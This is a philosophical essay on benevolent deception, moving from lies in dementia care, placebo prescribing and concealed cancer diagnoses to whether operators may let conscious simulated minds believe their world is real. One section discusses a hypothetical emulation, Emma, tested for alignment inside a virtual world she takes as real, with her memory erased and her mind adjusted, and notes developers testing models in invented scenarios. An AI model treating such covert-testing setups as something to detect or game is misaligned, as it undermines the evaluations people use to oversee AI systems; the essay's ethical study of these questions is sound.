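# Kind deception in dementia care, placebo treatment and concealed diagnoses, and what it implies for digital minds in a simulated world

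## Kind deception in medicine and the case of a simulated town

Kind deception, which philosophers also call benevolent or paternalistic deception, means deceiving people for their own good. The best-known examples come from medicine and nursing. Carers lie to people with dementia, doctors have prescribed sham treatments as if they were real, and for generations doctors hid fatal diagnoses from their patients. Defenders of these practices give different reasons for each. All of these reasons bear on the more speculative question of whether it would be acceptable to let conscious inhabitants of a computer simulation believe that their world was not a simulation.

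Three invented cases illustrate the medical practices. An eighty-four-year-old widower with dementia asks a care worker where his wife is. She died six years ago, and whenever staff have told him so, he has wept as though hearing it for the first time, then later asked again. The care worker says his wife is at her sister's. In the second case, a woman tells her doctor about years of back pain for which he can find no cause. He hands her a bottle of sugar pills and says, "Take one morning and evening. A lot of my patients feel better on these." In the third, set in 1955, a surgeon finds a stomach cancer that he cannot remove. He tells the patient that it is an ulcer and that he should rest and eat lightly.

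### Lying, deceiving and keeping quiet

The surgeon and the care worker both lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, gives much the same definition as Bok and traces it back to Augustine. Bok is a philosopher, and her 1978 book *Lying* is still the usual starting point. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, the surgeon would still have lied even if the surgeon had misread the growth and the patient had an ulcer after all.

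The doctor with the sugar pills may have said nothing untrue, since many of his patients do feel better, but he still deceives the woman. Deception is intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, and a person can do it with words, silence, surroundings or props such as the doctor's pill bottle. In a similar example from Fullinwider, a doctor has seen bad preliminary findings but walks in looking cheerful and says, truthfully, that the test results will not be ready until tomorrow.

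Withholding a truth means leaving it unsaid, and it is deception only when the person who keeps quiet intends to keep a false belief in place. In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, imagine two young patients in hospital in late December. One asks whether he will be home for Christmas, and his doctor, who is sure that he won't be, says yes. The other doesn't ask but talks excitedly about Christmas dinner, and his doctor, who thinks this unrealistic, doesn't correct him. Both doctors want to spare a child's feelings and both children end up with the same false belief, so Cox and Fritz see no moral difference between them. They limit the point to relevant information, which excludes details like the colour of the doctor's socks, and cite the philosopher Piers Benn's test, on which concealment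 deceives only where people would reasonably expect the other person to speak up.

Kant instead distinguished the reticent man, who says what is true but not the whole truth, from the dishonest man, who says what he knows to be false. He made the distinction in a 1792 letter to Maria von Herbert, who had asked his advice after confessing a lie to the man she loved. Kant told her that such a lie may do no harm, but "it is not on that account innocent". The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, found ordinary opinion divided. Some people thought it legitimate to mislead an inquirer so long as one stated no falsehood, while others called that distinction "mere formalism". The example of the two boys is a good argument for the second view when silence is meant to leave someone with a false belief. It does not show that all silence is deceit, and Kant's reticent man need not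 have that aim.

Everyone in these examples also acts paternalistically, meaning that they override or bypass a person's own choice for that person's good. Not every kind lie does this. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, points out that a lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding benefits somebody else. By contrast, police officers who tell a woman that her husband died instantly, when he died slowly and in pain, lie to her for her own sake. Their lie is an awkward case because it need not steer any particular decision of hers. Stokke suggests that it may still interfere with her autonomy if autonomy means something broader than making choices. If autonomy is the ability to direct her life by her own values and judgement, other people undermine it when they deceive her about that life.

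### The default case against lying for someone's good

The more useful arguments about lying come from people who accept that some lies are justified and want to know which. Kant thought that no good purpose could excuse a lie, even one told to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, but few philosophers have agreed with him.

In *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies* (1984), Hill observes that most lies are easy to condemn because they hurt someone, break a promise, or damage trust when they come out. Hill then asks why a lie still seems open to objection when none of this applies, and the liar means it kindly and expects it to do no harm.

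Korsgaard, in *Two Arguments Against Lying* (1988) and *What's Wrong With Lying?*, compares two answers. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has to say that kind lies usually turn out badly, and the usual explanation is that people are the best judges of their own good. Korsgaard thinks this explanation undermines itself. If others can establish as a matter of fact what is good for a person, there should be experts on it, and there is no particular reason why each of us should be the expert on our own case. The objection to lying also fails when the liar does know better, as a surgeon who has treated dying patients for thirty years may well think he does.

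The Kantian answer is that a person has the right to decide what counts as good in her life because it is her life, whether or not she is the best judge of it. Korsgaard compares this to the vote. If a political scientist proved that a panel of experts would pick better rulers than the public does, most people would not give up their votes, and would hope that somebody could refute the proof. She also imagines that I steal your registration card, vote in your place, and explain that I chose the candidate you would have chosen. You may be less upset, but I have still taken the decision from you. A liar who says "you would have agreed anyway" has also taken a decision from the person he lied to.

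Korsgaard does allow exceptions. Lies and force are the two ways of taking a decision away from someone, so she holds that a paternalistic lie is justified only where paternalistic force would be, with people who cannot use their reason or whose use of it some condition has severely damaged. People routinely ignore this and lie to someone who is merely upset, though they would never restrain him. The surgeon of 1955 could not have locked up a sane man to protect his peace of mind, and on this view he was no more justified in lying to him about an ulcer. The liar also may not treat disagreement as incapacity. Korsgaard reports the story of a physician who told a patient that he was probably dying, learned that he had gone home and killed himself, felt "burned", and resolved not to tell patients such things again. Korsgaard replies that the decision was the patient's to make unless the physician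 had some independent sign that he was incompetent.

Hill also bases his argument on autonomy, but he allows a little more deception. As Stokke quotes him, people have a right to make their own decisions about matters deeply affecting their lives, without being manipulated or having their view of the options distorted, and this right gives way when interference is needed to "avert a major disaster". His example is a woman who conceals something from her roommate so that the roommate will not ring an ex-boyfriend. A bad boyfriend is not a major disaster, so the exception does not cover her, but it would presumably cover a husband who hides sleeping pills to prevent a suicide.

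Bok argues from trust, in two steps that Fullinwider sets out. First, nobody could learn or plan much if people did not generally tell the truth, so everyone gains from the practice. Second, a liar relies on other people to keep up the practice while making an exception for himself, which is unfair. This creates a strong presumption against lying. Telling the truth needs no special reason, but a would-be deceiver must give a reason for lying, and it must be one that a reasonable public would accept. Bok requires this public test because liars are poor judges of their own lies. They readily find good reasons for lies they plan to tell but almost never for lies told to them.

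Sidgwick observed that most people "would not hesitate to speak falsely to an invalid" if the truth might bring on a dangerous shock. He thought that once we admit even one benevolent deception, we can settle the limits only by weighing the gain from each lie against the damage to mutual confidence. Korsgaard seeks a firmer limit by comparing deception with force, but that comparison is the most contestable step in her argument. Plenty of people who would never use force on a grieving friend will falsely tell her that the funeral flowers were lovely, and feel that they have done something much less serious. Other critics focus on autonomy. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues against Korsgaard that a lie to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy, and *A Time to Lie* (2011) proposes revising Hill's view to permit certain benevolent lies without counting them as paternalistic.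 Both papers argue for exceptions, so a deceiver who relies on one still has to show that it applies.

Dementia raises a different difficulty. MacKenzie (2021) notes in *Caring by Lying* that if the widower is still an autonomous agent, the care worker acts wrongly under the Kantian picture. If he is not and never will be again, the Kantian picture does not apply to her conduct, because it concerns only autonomous agents. MacKenzie finds neither conclusion satisfying.

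### The simulated town

Suppose a computer runs a town of 10,000 digital minds, which are minds that exist as running programs. They keep shops, fall in love and sit on committees, and they are mostly content. They believe that their world is not simulated, though most of them, like most people outside, have never put this belief into words. The operators, who run the simulation and decide what its inhabitants can learn, know that the town is simulated.

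The operators might say nothing. They might give a false answer to a direct question. For example, a resident might ask the town librarian, whose words an operator supplies, whether the world could be a simulation, and the librarian might say it is not. Or the operators might plant false evidence, such as by altering an amateur physicist's readings when those readings begin to reveal a grid in the fine structure of space.

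The librarian's answer is a lie of the same sort as the surgeon's. Operators who plant evidence mislead as the doctor does with his bottle, without anyone having to say anything untrue. Silence is harder to classify. If the operators made the town look unsimulated so that its inhabitants would believe it was real, they have deceived them through their surroundings before anyone asks, and silence only prolongs the deception. If they built the town for some other purpose and merely foresaw what its inhabitants would assume, they are withholding a truth, which becomes deception when they keep quiet to protect that assumption. Benn's test gives an odd result here, because the inhabitants cannot expect candour from operators they have never heard of, though they would surely expect it if they knew the operators existed.

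The example assumes that the inhabitants are conscious and matter morally. Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that simulated beings can in principle have full moral status. Others doubt that a program could be conscious at all, and Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons. If the doubters are right, there is nobody in the town to deceive. The example also assumes that the inhabitants have ordinary adult abilities. Unlike the widower, they could understand the truth about their world, remember it the next morning and argue about it.

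Simulated people can have adult abilities and still depend on others. Chomanski compares them to very small children, who need other people to survive, except that a simulated person's dependence may last for their whole existence. He borrows Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one party lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from another party, who is free to refuse. To flourish, simulated people might well need to know what sort of world they live in, and the operators are almost their only source of that knowledge. Chomanski quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's conclusion that whoever manages such a world has "the obligations of a god", but this leaves open whether those obligations include candour.

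Chalmers also holds that most ordinary beliefs in a simulated world would be true. On his account, a baker there who thinks there is bread on the shelf is right, because the bread exists as a digital object. But the belief at issue here is that the world is not simulated, which is false on his account too.

### Arguing from precedent

The philosopher Barry Dainton objects that the makers of such worlds wrongfully deceive the people in them. Someone defending the operators might reply that the care worker did nothing wrong when she left the contented widower with a false belief because the truth would upset him, and that the operators are doing the same thing.

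Chomanski clearly states this way of arguing, which he takes from Michael Huemer (2010). General theories such as utilitarianism are too controversial to build on, so Huemer aims to start from "widely shared ethical intuitions about relatively specific cases" and draw a parallel to the disputed case. Resemblance alone is not enough, since any two cases resemble each other in some way. The verdict carries over only if the condition that justified the act in the accepted case also holds in the new one. We therefore have to find that condition first, by changing one feature of the case at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes.

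Chomanski does this with a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to let a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child's body will contain a device that can rewrite its personality or kill it, and Balthasar will hold the controls. Chomanski judges that Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but not in a world of selfish people who enjoy the suffering of others. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so vulnerability alone cannot make accepting wrong. Accepting is wrong in the second world because of what Balthasar is likely to do with his power.

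We can do the same with the widower. Suppose his memory were restored and nothing else changed. He was still cheerful until he asked about his wife, she is still dead, and the news will still hurt him badly. Hardly anyone would now let the care worker tell him that she is at her sister's. His contentment and the pain of the truth are the same as before, so even together they cannot have been enough to justify the lie. The defender of the operators was relying on exactly these two considerations.

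Medicine also shows how a precedent can be applied beyond the cases that justified it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of*, philosophers until the late twentieth century often treated withholding a fatal diagnosis as a standard exception to truthfulness, on the ground that the expected distress outweighed the presumption in favour of telling. That exception then became the model for what doctors told patients about other things, much of which can hardly have been as distressing. A precedent can also lose its support. Most of the surgeon's profession agreed with him in 1955, but a surgeon who did the same today would not have that support, so anyone who cites him as a precedent now has to justify what he did.

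If a precedent does not apply to the operators, some other reason might still justify their deception. But the presumption against deceiving people for their own good applies to them as it does to the surgeon, so they have to find that reason. By Korsgaard's test, it would have to be strong enough to justify using force on 10,000 sane adults for their own good.

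## The objection that simulated people are wrongfully deceived

### Dainton's objection

In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) set out the charge that the operators of a simulation wrongfully deceive the people in it. He did so while considering two moral scruples that might stop later generations from creating simulated lives. He had argued that if those generations can produce conscious human lives cheaply and in large numbers, we may well be living such lives ourselves.

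One objection is that a simulated life is worth less than a real one, so nobody should impose it on anyone. Dainton finds this weak, because a somewhat less valuable life can still be well worth living, and he doubts that simulated lives are worth less. People distrust simulated lives partly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives users whatever pleasant experiences they choose. Its users do nothing and meet nobody, because the program sets every experience in advance. In the simulations that interest Dainton, as in the simulated town, people make their own decisions and deal with other conscious people. He cannot see why the undetectable absence of a material world should make their lives much less valuable.

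He takes what he calls the Deception Objection more seriously. It has three steps: simulated people believe their lives are real when they are virtual, the simulators deliberately cause and maintain this mistake, and doing that to people is clearly wrong.

Chalmers would limit the first step to beliefs about whether the world is simulated, since he counts most of what the town's baker believes as true. Dainton partly agrees. People who share a simulated world can investigate it together and tell appearance from reality inside it, so it has some features of a real world. The second step covers both creating a false belief and maintaining it, and an excuse for one may not excuse the other. Dainton asserts the third step without arguing for it. The general presumption against deceiving people supports that step if it also protects simulated people.

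Dainton adds that a simulation need not deceive anyone, since its inhabitants might know what they are. The false belief that they are not simulated is unavoidable only when the simulators want to copy people who hold it. His main example is an ancestor simulation, which reruns human history. Few people today think they live in a simulation, so few of their faithful copies would think so either. The town's residents are not copies of anyone, so its operators could tell them the truth, for example with a notice in the library, without making any historical record less accurate.

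The objection is also stronger against some simulations than others. Whoever runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people over thousands of years of their time. Dainton contrasts this with a tired twenty-second-century worker who takes a short holiday in England during the Napoleonic wars. A technology that acts directly on her brain makes her believe, for a couple of days, that she is an ordinary person of that period. Dainton sees nothing wrong in this, because the worker freely chose a brief and harmless delusion for herself.

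The holidaymaker is mistaken about more than the baker is. Dainton describes people whose own memories and character have been replaced by artificial ones as doubly deceived, because they are wrong about their minds as well as their surroundings. The baker knows who he is and whom he married, and is wrong about one very large fact. The holiday is still the better case because the holidaymaker agreed to it and the baker did not, so the amount of false belief does not decide the matter.

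### What operators owe to simulated people

The third step of the objection assumes that simulated people have the same claim to honesty as anyone else. Chalmers offers partial support for this with two thought experiments. He thinks that a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, has no moral status, while a philosophical Vulcan, which is conscious but has no emotions, has full moral status. He therefore takes consciousness to be what a being needs to matter morally, and he thinks a simulated being can have it.

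Nobody could lie to a Vulcan to spare its feelings, because it has none, but if Chalmers is right, other people would still owe it something. So even if the town's operators keep the residents content, they may owe them more than that.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), start from the premise that one being can deserve less consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them explains why. They argue that some possible artificial minds would not differ from us in any relevant way. They also think that people who create a conscious being owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and largely for how its life goes. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god because that person has this responsibility in an extreme form.

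This matters most for operators who have only kept quiet. If you were adopted, a stranger who knows and never tells you has probably done nothing wrong, but your parents may well have wronged you by staying silent, even if they never said anything false. The operators are much more like the parents, so they cannot excuse their silence by saying it was none of their business.

The residents have an adult's claim to the truth because they have both full moral status and the abilities of adults. Full moral status alone would not be enough, since four-year-olds have it too, and parents tell them many untrue things.

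If operators owe simulated people honesty, they may one day owe it to a great many. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) forecast the number of digital minds up to 2050. One category, "simulants", closely resembles the residents of the town. Simulants live mainly in simulated environments, where they pursue their own goals and form relationships and societies, while humans watch them for entertainment, study them or leave them alone. Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether it is conscious. Simulants rate high on four of these traits and moderate on the other, so they are among the forecast's strongest candidates for digital minds.

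The numbers come from a model that draws at random from ranges of guesses. For each kind of digital mind, Shiller guesses when a usable product will appear, how many people might want it, how quickly it will spread and what share of those people will ever buy it. The median results for every kind add up to about 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050, and the means add up to about 12 billion. The means are higher because a few unlikely runs produce enormous populations, and simulants are one of the main groups in those runs. Shiller calls simulants highly speculative, since they serve no obvious need and might cause controversy, but thinks they could be the largest group. Many might exist only briefly or off and on, unlike the residents of the town.

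Computing power would probably not be an obstacle. Shiller uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the abilities of a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, the town's 10,000 minds would need 10^19 operations a second, less than a thousandth of the AI computing capacity that Shiller assumes for 2025. This figure excludes the computing needed to simulate the streets and the weather.

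### The good of existing

Dainton suggests that simulators might admit that deception is wrong but think this deception too minor to outweigh "the boon of existence". He does not endorse this answer. He is guessing at what later generations might think, and he says they might equally take the objection to heart and run fewer simulations, or restrict them for a self-interested reason unrelated to deception.

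The answer assumes that the residents' lives are good for them. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, mentions in passing that someone might argue an emulated life has no value if the person living it is so badly mistaken about their situation. Kent was imagining one emulated human among companions who might be mere scenery, and he responded by considering a whole community of emulated people instead. The residents of the town are already such a community. Chalmers argues that life in a rich virtual world is about as valuable as life on a newly terraformed planet, which is about as valuable as ordinary life. So the operators can reasonably claim that existing has been good for the residents.

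It is harder to see how this excuses the deception. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider the same defence of a company that mistreats Emma, an imaginary emulation of a human brain. They quote Schwitzgebel's example of someone who supports a large pay rise for a colleague and later punches her in the nose. She may have gained more from the rise than she lost from the punch, but the punch still wronged her. Bradley and Saad add that a benefit to one person does not repair a wrong to another. In the town, the florist's happy life does not compensate the amateur physicist who spent twenty years on readings the operators had altered.

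A strict utilitarian, who cares only about the total of good and bad, may not accept this. But the good of existing does not justify the deception on that view either. The alternative to building the town was that none of these people would ever live, but when the librarian answers a resident's question years later, the alternative to deception is that the same people go on living and know the truth. Suppose that the rest of their lives is worth *B*, apart from any effect of the deception or of learning about it. The deception reduces that value by *d*, and the distress of learning the truth would reduce it by *c*. The residents have *B* − *d* if the operators keep up the deception, and *B* − *c* if the operators tell them. Since *B* is the same in both cases, it is not a reason to choose either. The operators need to show that *c* is larger than *d*, meaning that learning the truth would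 harm the residents more than the deception does.

The same point applies to a couple who agree to use donated sperm only on the condition that they never tell the child. When their daughter is thirty, she asks her father whether he is her biological father. She would not exist without that agreement, and she may be very glad she does, but she will go on existing whichever answer he gives.

The comparison changes if telling the residents would end the town, perhaps because the investors who pay for the computer would switch it off. *B* really would be at stake, and silence might be justified. But the reason would be the present danger to the residents, which would justify silence just as strongly if the town had come into being by accident. The people making the threat could not use that danger to justify their own silence. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma's developers, who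 cannot claim self-defence if they destroy her, because they knowingly created the danger.

So the operators have a reply to a resident who complains that they should never have made her, but they have not yet explained why they never told her what she was.

### Emma, and whose benefit the deception serves

In Bradley and Saad's story, a company in 2080 scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and combines the scans into one computer program, Emma, who comes to think at least as well as an ordinary adult. Before selling her work, the company wants to make sure her goals are compatible with human interests, so it places her in a virtual world that she takes to be real and watches how she behaves when she doesn't know anyone is testing her. If the company dislikes what she does, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes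 she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of her training lasts about ten million years for her, but just under two years in the outside world.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company is likely to wrong Emma, such as making her suffer and deleting many copies of her. They treat the deception as a wrong in its own right, without relying on Kant's view that every lie is wrong. They object that the company deceives her on an enormous scale and "not primarily for [her] benefit". They compare this to lying about one's military service to gain an advantage, which seems wrong even if it does nobody much harm.

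Emma's case differs from the medical cases because her developers do not deceive her for her own benefit. The care worker, the doctor with the sugar pills and the surgeon could each tell the person they deceived, "I did it for you." They may have misjudged what was good for that person, or had no right to decide it, but they can at least argue that they were trying to help. Emma's developers deceive her to protect other people and to make her more useful, and they would have the same reasons to do so even if the truth would make her happier. Scale alone would not separate her case from the others. The surgeon's patient may have believed for the rest of his life that he had an ulcer, and a surgeon who meant well could have meant equally well by a longer or more elaborate deception.

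The developers therefore cannot rely on medical precedents, which concern when a person's own good can justify deceiving that person. They would have to argue that other people's safety justifies the deception, which is closer to the usual case for undercover policing than to the case for sparing a widower's feelings. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments, since people have often harmed outsiders for the sake of their own group. They are also unconvinced by the argument that a company's less scrupulous rivals would otherwise get there first, because a company that acts on this fear helps create the race it fears. They do not claim that every justification must fail.

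AI developers already test their models in invented situations, and some people in the field have begun to discuss how honest developers should be with the models. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other considerations, such as testing behaviour in artificial scenarios. Lukas Finnveden proposed in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that developers reserve a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be true, so that a model could recognise a sincere offer. Neither defends deceptive tests as a kindness to the model.

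The town's operators look much better than Emma's developers. They do not hurt the residents or erase their memories, and the residents' friends are real people, while some of Emma's apparent relationships are illusions. But the residents' contentment does not show that the operators deceive them for the residents' benefit. A university might run the town to study how small communities govern themselves, and keep the study secret because it fears that people who knew about it would behave differently. The deception would then serve the research, even if the residents were perfectly happy.

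One test is whether the operators would tell the residents the truth if they learned that the residents would be better off knowing. If they would, their deception is at least kind, and the medical debates may bear on it. If they would still keep quiet, they are in the same position as Emma's developers.

The operators might try to avoid the problem by designing residents who would not mind being deceived. Bradley and Saad discuss a related example from a later paper by Schwitzgebel and Garza, in which engineers build a conscious space probe that longs to dive into the sun. The probe knows its makers gave it this wish, and it approves. Bradley and Saad still have doubts, partly because they think such a being should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them. A resident who does not know she has a designer cannot ask whether the designer chose her values well.

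For the same reason, the lack of complaints in the town should give the operators little comfort. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company eventually tells Emma that she is an emulation inside its research centre. When it asks her what she wants, she says she would prefer to leave. She could not have asked to leave earlier, because she believed she was already out in the world.

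## When the person cannot take in the truth: lies in dementia care

The widower's care worker is doing what most people in her job do. When James and colleagues surveyed nurses and care staff in the UK in 2006, 96 per cent admitted lying to people with dementia. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, reports that about 90 per cent of dementia nurses in an Italian study by Cantone and colleagues thought such lies acceptable, especially to prevent or reduce aggressive behaviour. In a survey of psychiatrists in north-east England, 69 per cent of respondents had lied to patients who lacked the mental capacity to make their own decisions, believing it was best for them. That figure is less reliable, because only about 29 of the 76 psychiatrists (38 per cent) replied.

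Surveys like these depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, as do interviews, such as those Turner and colleagues held with general hospital staff for a 2016 paper. Murray, Thompson and colleagues were the first to watch staff at work, in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (2024). Their lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two English hospital wards for people with moderate to severe dementia, and the staff knew what she was recording. In 338 hours she noted 250 untruths from 63 staff members, or about three every four hours.

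The team counted anything short of the whole truth, so the total includes jokes like "See you later alligator", which deceived nobody. But the largest category was plain falsehoods. When one patient kept asking for their mother, a healthcare assistant replied that the mother was at home and fine. None of the lies in this category came from a care plan, the written record of how staff have agreed to look after a patient. Staff often lied almost by reflex. When another patient shouted for bread, an assistant promised to fetch it from the fridge, went out by one door, came back by another and sat in a different chair. By then the patient had stopped shouting and did not recognise the assistant.

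Care home staff disagree about whether it is acceptable to lie to someone with dementia. In *Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Flexibility are Key Influences* (2025), a study of how staff uphold residents' human rights, a short invented case led them to debate the question.

### What counts as a therapeutic lie

A therapeutic lie is a lie told to a person in care to relieve their distress or meet one of their needs. In *Key Dimensions of Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care*, Mills, Jackman and colleagues (2019) asked 17 clinicians who regularly visited care homes to describe lies they had heard staff tell. The clinicians gave 45 examples. Ten trainee psychologists then sorted these into piles of similar lies, and a statistical program grouped those the trainees had most often put in the same pile.

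The larger of the two main groups was lies about somebody else. Staff told residents that they would see a relative later, that the relative was safe, or that the relative was away for some ordinary reason. The relative was often dead, or was a child who had long since grown up. In 64 per cent of all the examples, the resident was worried about another person, such as a son who needed collecting from school.

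The other main group of lies concerned the residents themselves. Some went along with what the resident believed, as when staff told a man who wanted to go to work that he was on holiday. Mills and colleagues called the rest "fobbing off", where a resident wanted to use the telephone or find his car and staff said something false to close the subject.

Fobbing off is not therapeutic, because it does not address the resident's need. It may also be more common than the clinicians realised. Mills and colleagues classed nine of the 45 examples as fobbing off and thought that these lies served other people, including busy carers. The clinicians, however, judged that 96 per cent of the intentions behind the lies were in the resident's interests, and that staff never lied for their own benefit. They were guessing at other people's motives, and may have left out the worst examples. Staff had written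 only 13 of the 45 lies into a care plan, where colleagues could question them.

### The pain of the truth without its use

The usual justification for therapeutic lies depends on whether the person can use a painful truth. A man who learns that his wife has died will suffer, but he can also go to her funeral, mourn her and stop expecting her home. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* (2023), a study of Japanese care managers, gives the funeral and the chance to adjust to the loss as reasons for telling people with dementia about the death. The main reason against telling them is that they may forget and go through the same distress again. If the widower forgets the news within hours, he suffers without being able to use it, and if staff tell him every day for a month, he suffers the same shock each day.

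Both parts of this justification are necessary. Pain alone does not justify a lie, as the example of the widower with his memory restored showed, and neither does forgetting alone, because a carer can tell a man what day it is every time he asks.

The widower's distress may outlast his memory of the news. Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel tested something close to this in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (2014). They showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people, tested what they remembered soon afterwards, and asked them several times how they felt. The patients remembered very little about the films, and some remembered nothing, but about half an hour later they still felt sadder than they had before the sad clips.

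Carter (2021), in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, cites this experiment to argue that repeatedly telling people about a death can do compounding harm, because it stirs up grief they cannot work through when they no longer know what caused it. The experiment was small, and half an hour of sadness after a film is much milder than bereavement. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that distress stops mattering once the person has forgotten the reason for it. It is weaker evidence for lying, because good feelings also outlasted the films, and a carer can often produce good feelings by holding someone's hand.

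The justification also depends on the person being unable to retain the truth, and carers can get this wrong. Hughes, a psychiatrist who worked with dementia for 25 years, could not remember a case exactly like the standard one, in which a bereaved person keeps forgetting the death and carers have to lie for a long time as a matter of policy, but he did remember three other cases.

In one case, a man's wife died about a week after going into hospital, and his sons insisted that nobody tell him. He became so agitated and violent that staff gave him psychiatric drugs, and the next step would have been compulsory detention. A staff member then told him anyway. He was very upset, but his agitation faded, he attended a small memorial, and he came off the drugs. In the second case, a woman's son told her that her husband had died. She showed no distress, ignored any later mention of it, and still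 enjoyed photograph albums with his picture in them.

The third case was closer to the widower's. A woman with severe memory loss had lost her husband and her son in quick succession, and each time she was told, she wept as if she had never heard the news. Her carers and daughter agreed to keep telling her the truth, and it grew easier over time. When Hughes last saw her, years later, her mind was generally worse, but she mentioned her husband, stopped, and remembered on her own that both men were dead. She was sad but not overwhelmed.

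Three remembered cases cannot show how often people with dementia recover a truth like this. But the third woman was able to retain it, although anyone watching her in the early months would have said she could not.

### Carter's account of respectful deception

Most defenders of therapeutic lies say that they serve the person's interests. In *Ethical Deception?*, Carter (2020) goes further and argues that respect can require them. Carter first describes a doctor who tries to get a smoker to quit by telling him that his throat infection could be the start of cancer. The lie may do the smoker good, but it treats him as unable to act on accurate information. Carter then imagines Jack, who has accidentally run over the family cat and tells his three-year-old son that it has gone missing. It is much less clear that Jack has wronged the boy, because a three-year-old actually cannot do much with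 the truth.

Carter concludes that respecting people means respecting them for the abilities they have. Someone whose dementia prevents him from taking in new facts may still have a consistent picture of his life, in which he is forty and his wife is waiting at home. Carter calls such a picture a "parallel subjectivity" when it lasts and arises from the person's own abilities. A carer who insists on correcting it values the ability he has lost above the ones he has kept, which Carter regards as prejudice against people with cognitive disabilities.

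On this account, carers should first work out what need lies behind the person's question. They should then try omission, which means meeting that need without contradicting the person's belief. If that fails, they should try distraction, or moving the person on to something else. They should use immersion only if both fail. Immersion means answering from within the person's own picture of the world, and even then carers should stay as close to the truth as the need allows.

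Carter's main example is Garth, whose husband has recently died. Garth went to the funeral, but he keeps asking where his husband is. At first his carers may tell him the truth, because he might be able to remember it and grieve. If he keeps asking after repeated correction, they can reasonably conclude that his belief that his husband is alive has become lasting.

They then ask what he wants. If he asks while out in an unfamiliar place, he may be frightened, and they can offer to take him home. If he asks in his own armchair, he may be missing his family, and they can ring a relative or look through photographs with him. If this soothes him but he says it would be nice if his husband were there, the need may now be largely met, and a cup of tea or a walk may be enough.

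If he keeps asking, Carter would have them say "he can't be with us right now, but he loves you very much". Carter points out that little of this is false. If it comforts him, they should stop there.

Garth might ask to ring his husband, and one lie could lead to another. But Carter rules out having a carer impersonate the husband or take Garth out to search for him. A failed search would probably leave Garth feeling more abandoned, and a lie that made him distrust his carers would make it harder to meet his other needs. Sometimes carers will have to accept that they cannot meet the need.

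In a second case, Florence has believed for some time that she is pregnant, and one day she cries out that she is about to give birth. On this account, her carers should not contradict her lasting belief that she is pregnant, but they may contradict her passing belief that she is about to give birth, for instance by telling her that it is a false alarm and that they will look after her when the time comes.

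The rule about staying close to the truth is the weak point. Very few of the words in the sentence to Garth are false, but it will leave him believing that his husband is alive. The doctor with the sugar pills also stayed close to the truth and still deceived his patient. Short lies are easier for the next shift to repeat and less likely to make Garth wait by the door, but they deceive him just as much as long ones about what he asked.

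Carter's case for respect also gives stronger support to the claim that carers need not tell the truth than to the claim that they must lie. If Garth cannot use the truth, withholding it need not insult him, but it does not follow that carers owe him a falsehood. In his example, most of the help comes from the photographs, the company and the tea. Carter largely accepts this, and does not encourage lies that are unnecessary to avoid disruption or meet a need.

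Kennett and Matthews, in *Dementia, Truthfulness, and Respecting Agency*, give a different reason why going along with a false belief can be respectful. They discuss Mr Q, a former school janitor described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Mr Q mistook his nursing home for the school where he had worked, and the nuns who ran the home gave him keys to some of the cupboards and encouraged him to lock up at night. Kennett and Matthews use the philosopher David Velleman's theory that people can act effectively only if they can make sense of what they are doing. People briefly lose this understanding when they walk into a room and forget why. Mr Q would lose it all day long without his job, so the nuns were helping him to act as well as keeping him happy.

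### Whether truth still matters to the person

In *Truthfulness and Deceit in Dementia Care*, Byers (2021) rejects therapeutic lies, arguing that people owe each other "truthful regard". This means treating another person as someone to whom the truth matters, as it does to oneself. In Byers's view, a carer who lies stops treating the person this way and becomes condescending. But Byers allows for tact. If a friend tells you a story for the fifth time, you can listen without mentioning the other four and still regard her as someone to whom the truth matters.

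*Truth that Matters* (Maydan, 2023) argues, against Byers, that close relatives can lie to a person with dementia out of the same respectful judgement that Byers allows to a friend, because they know the person so well. The example is Maydan's great-grandmother Tsilya, who had Alzheimer's disease and used to try to leave the house at night for parties given by television celebrities. When nothing would distract her, Maydan's mother told her that the host had cancelled because of the weather.

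The two cases differ because the patient friend says nothing false, while Tsilya's granddaughter invents a cancelled party. The danger of a confused woman in her nineties going out alone at night excuses the invention, and it would equally have excused a paid carer who hardly knew her. Family knowledge matters more in judging whether the lie will work and whether Tsilya would have minded. Whether carers can presume someone's consent from what they know of her is a separate question.

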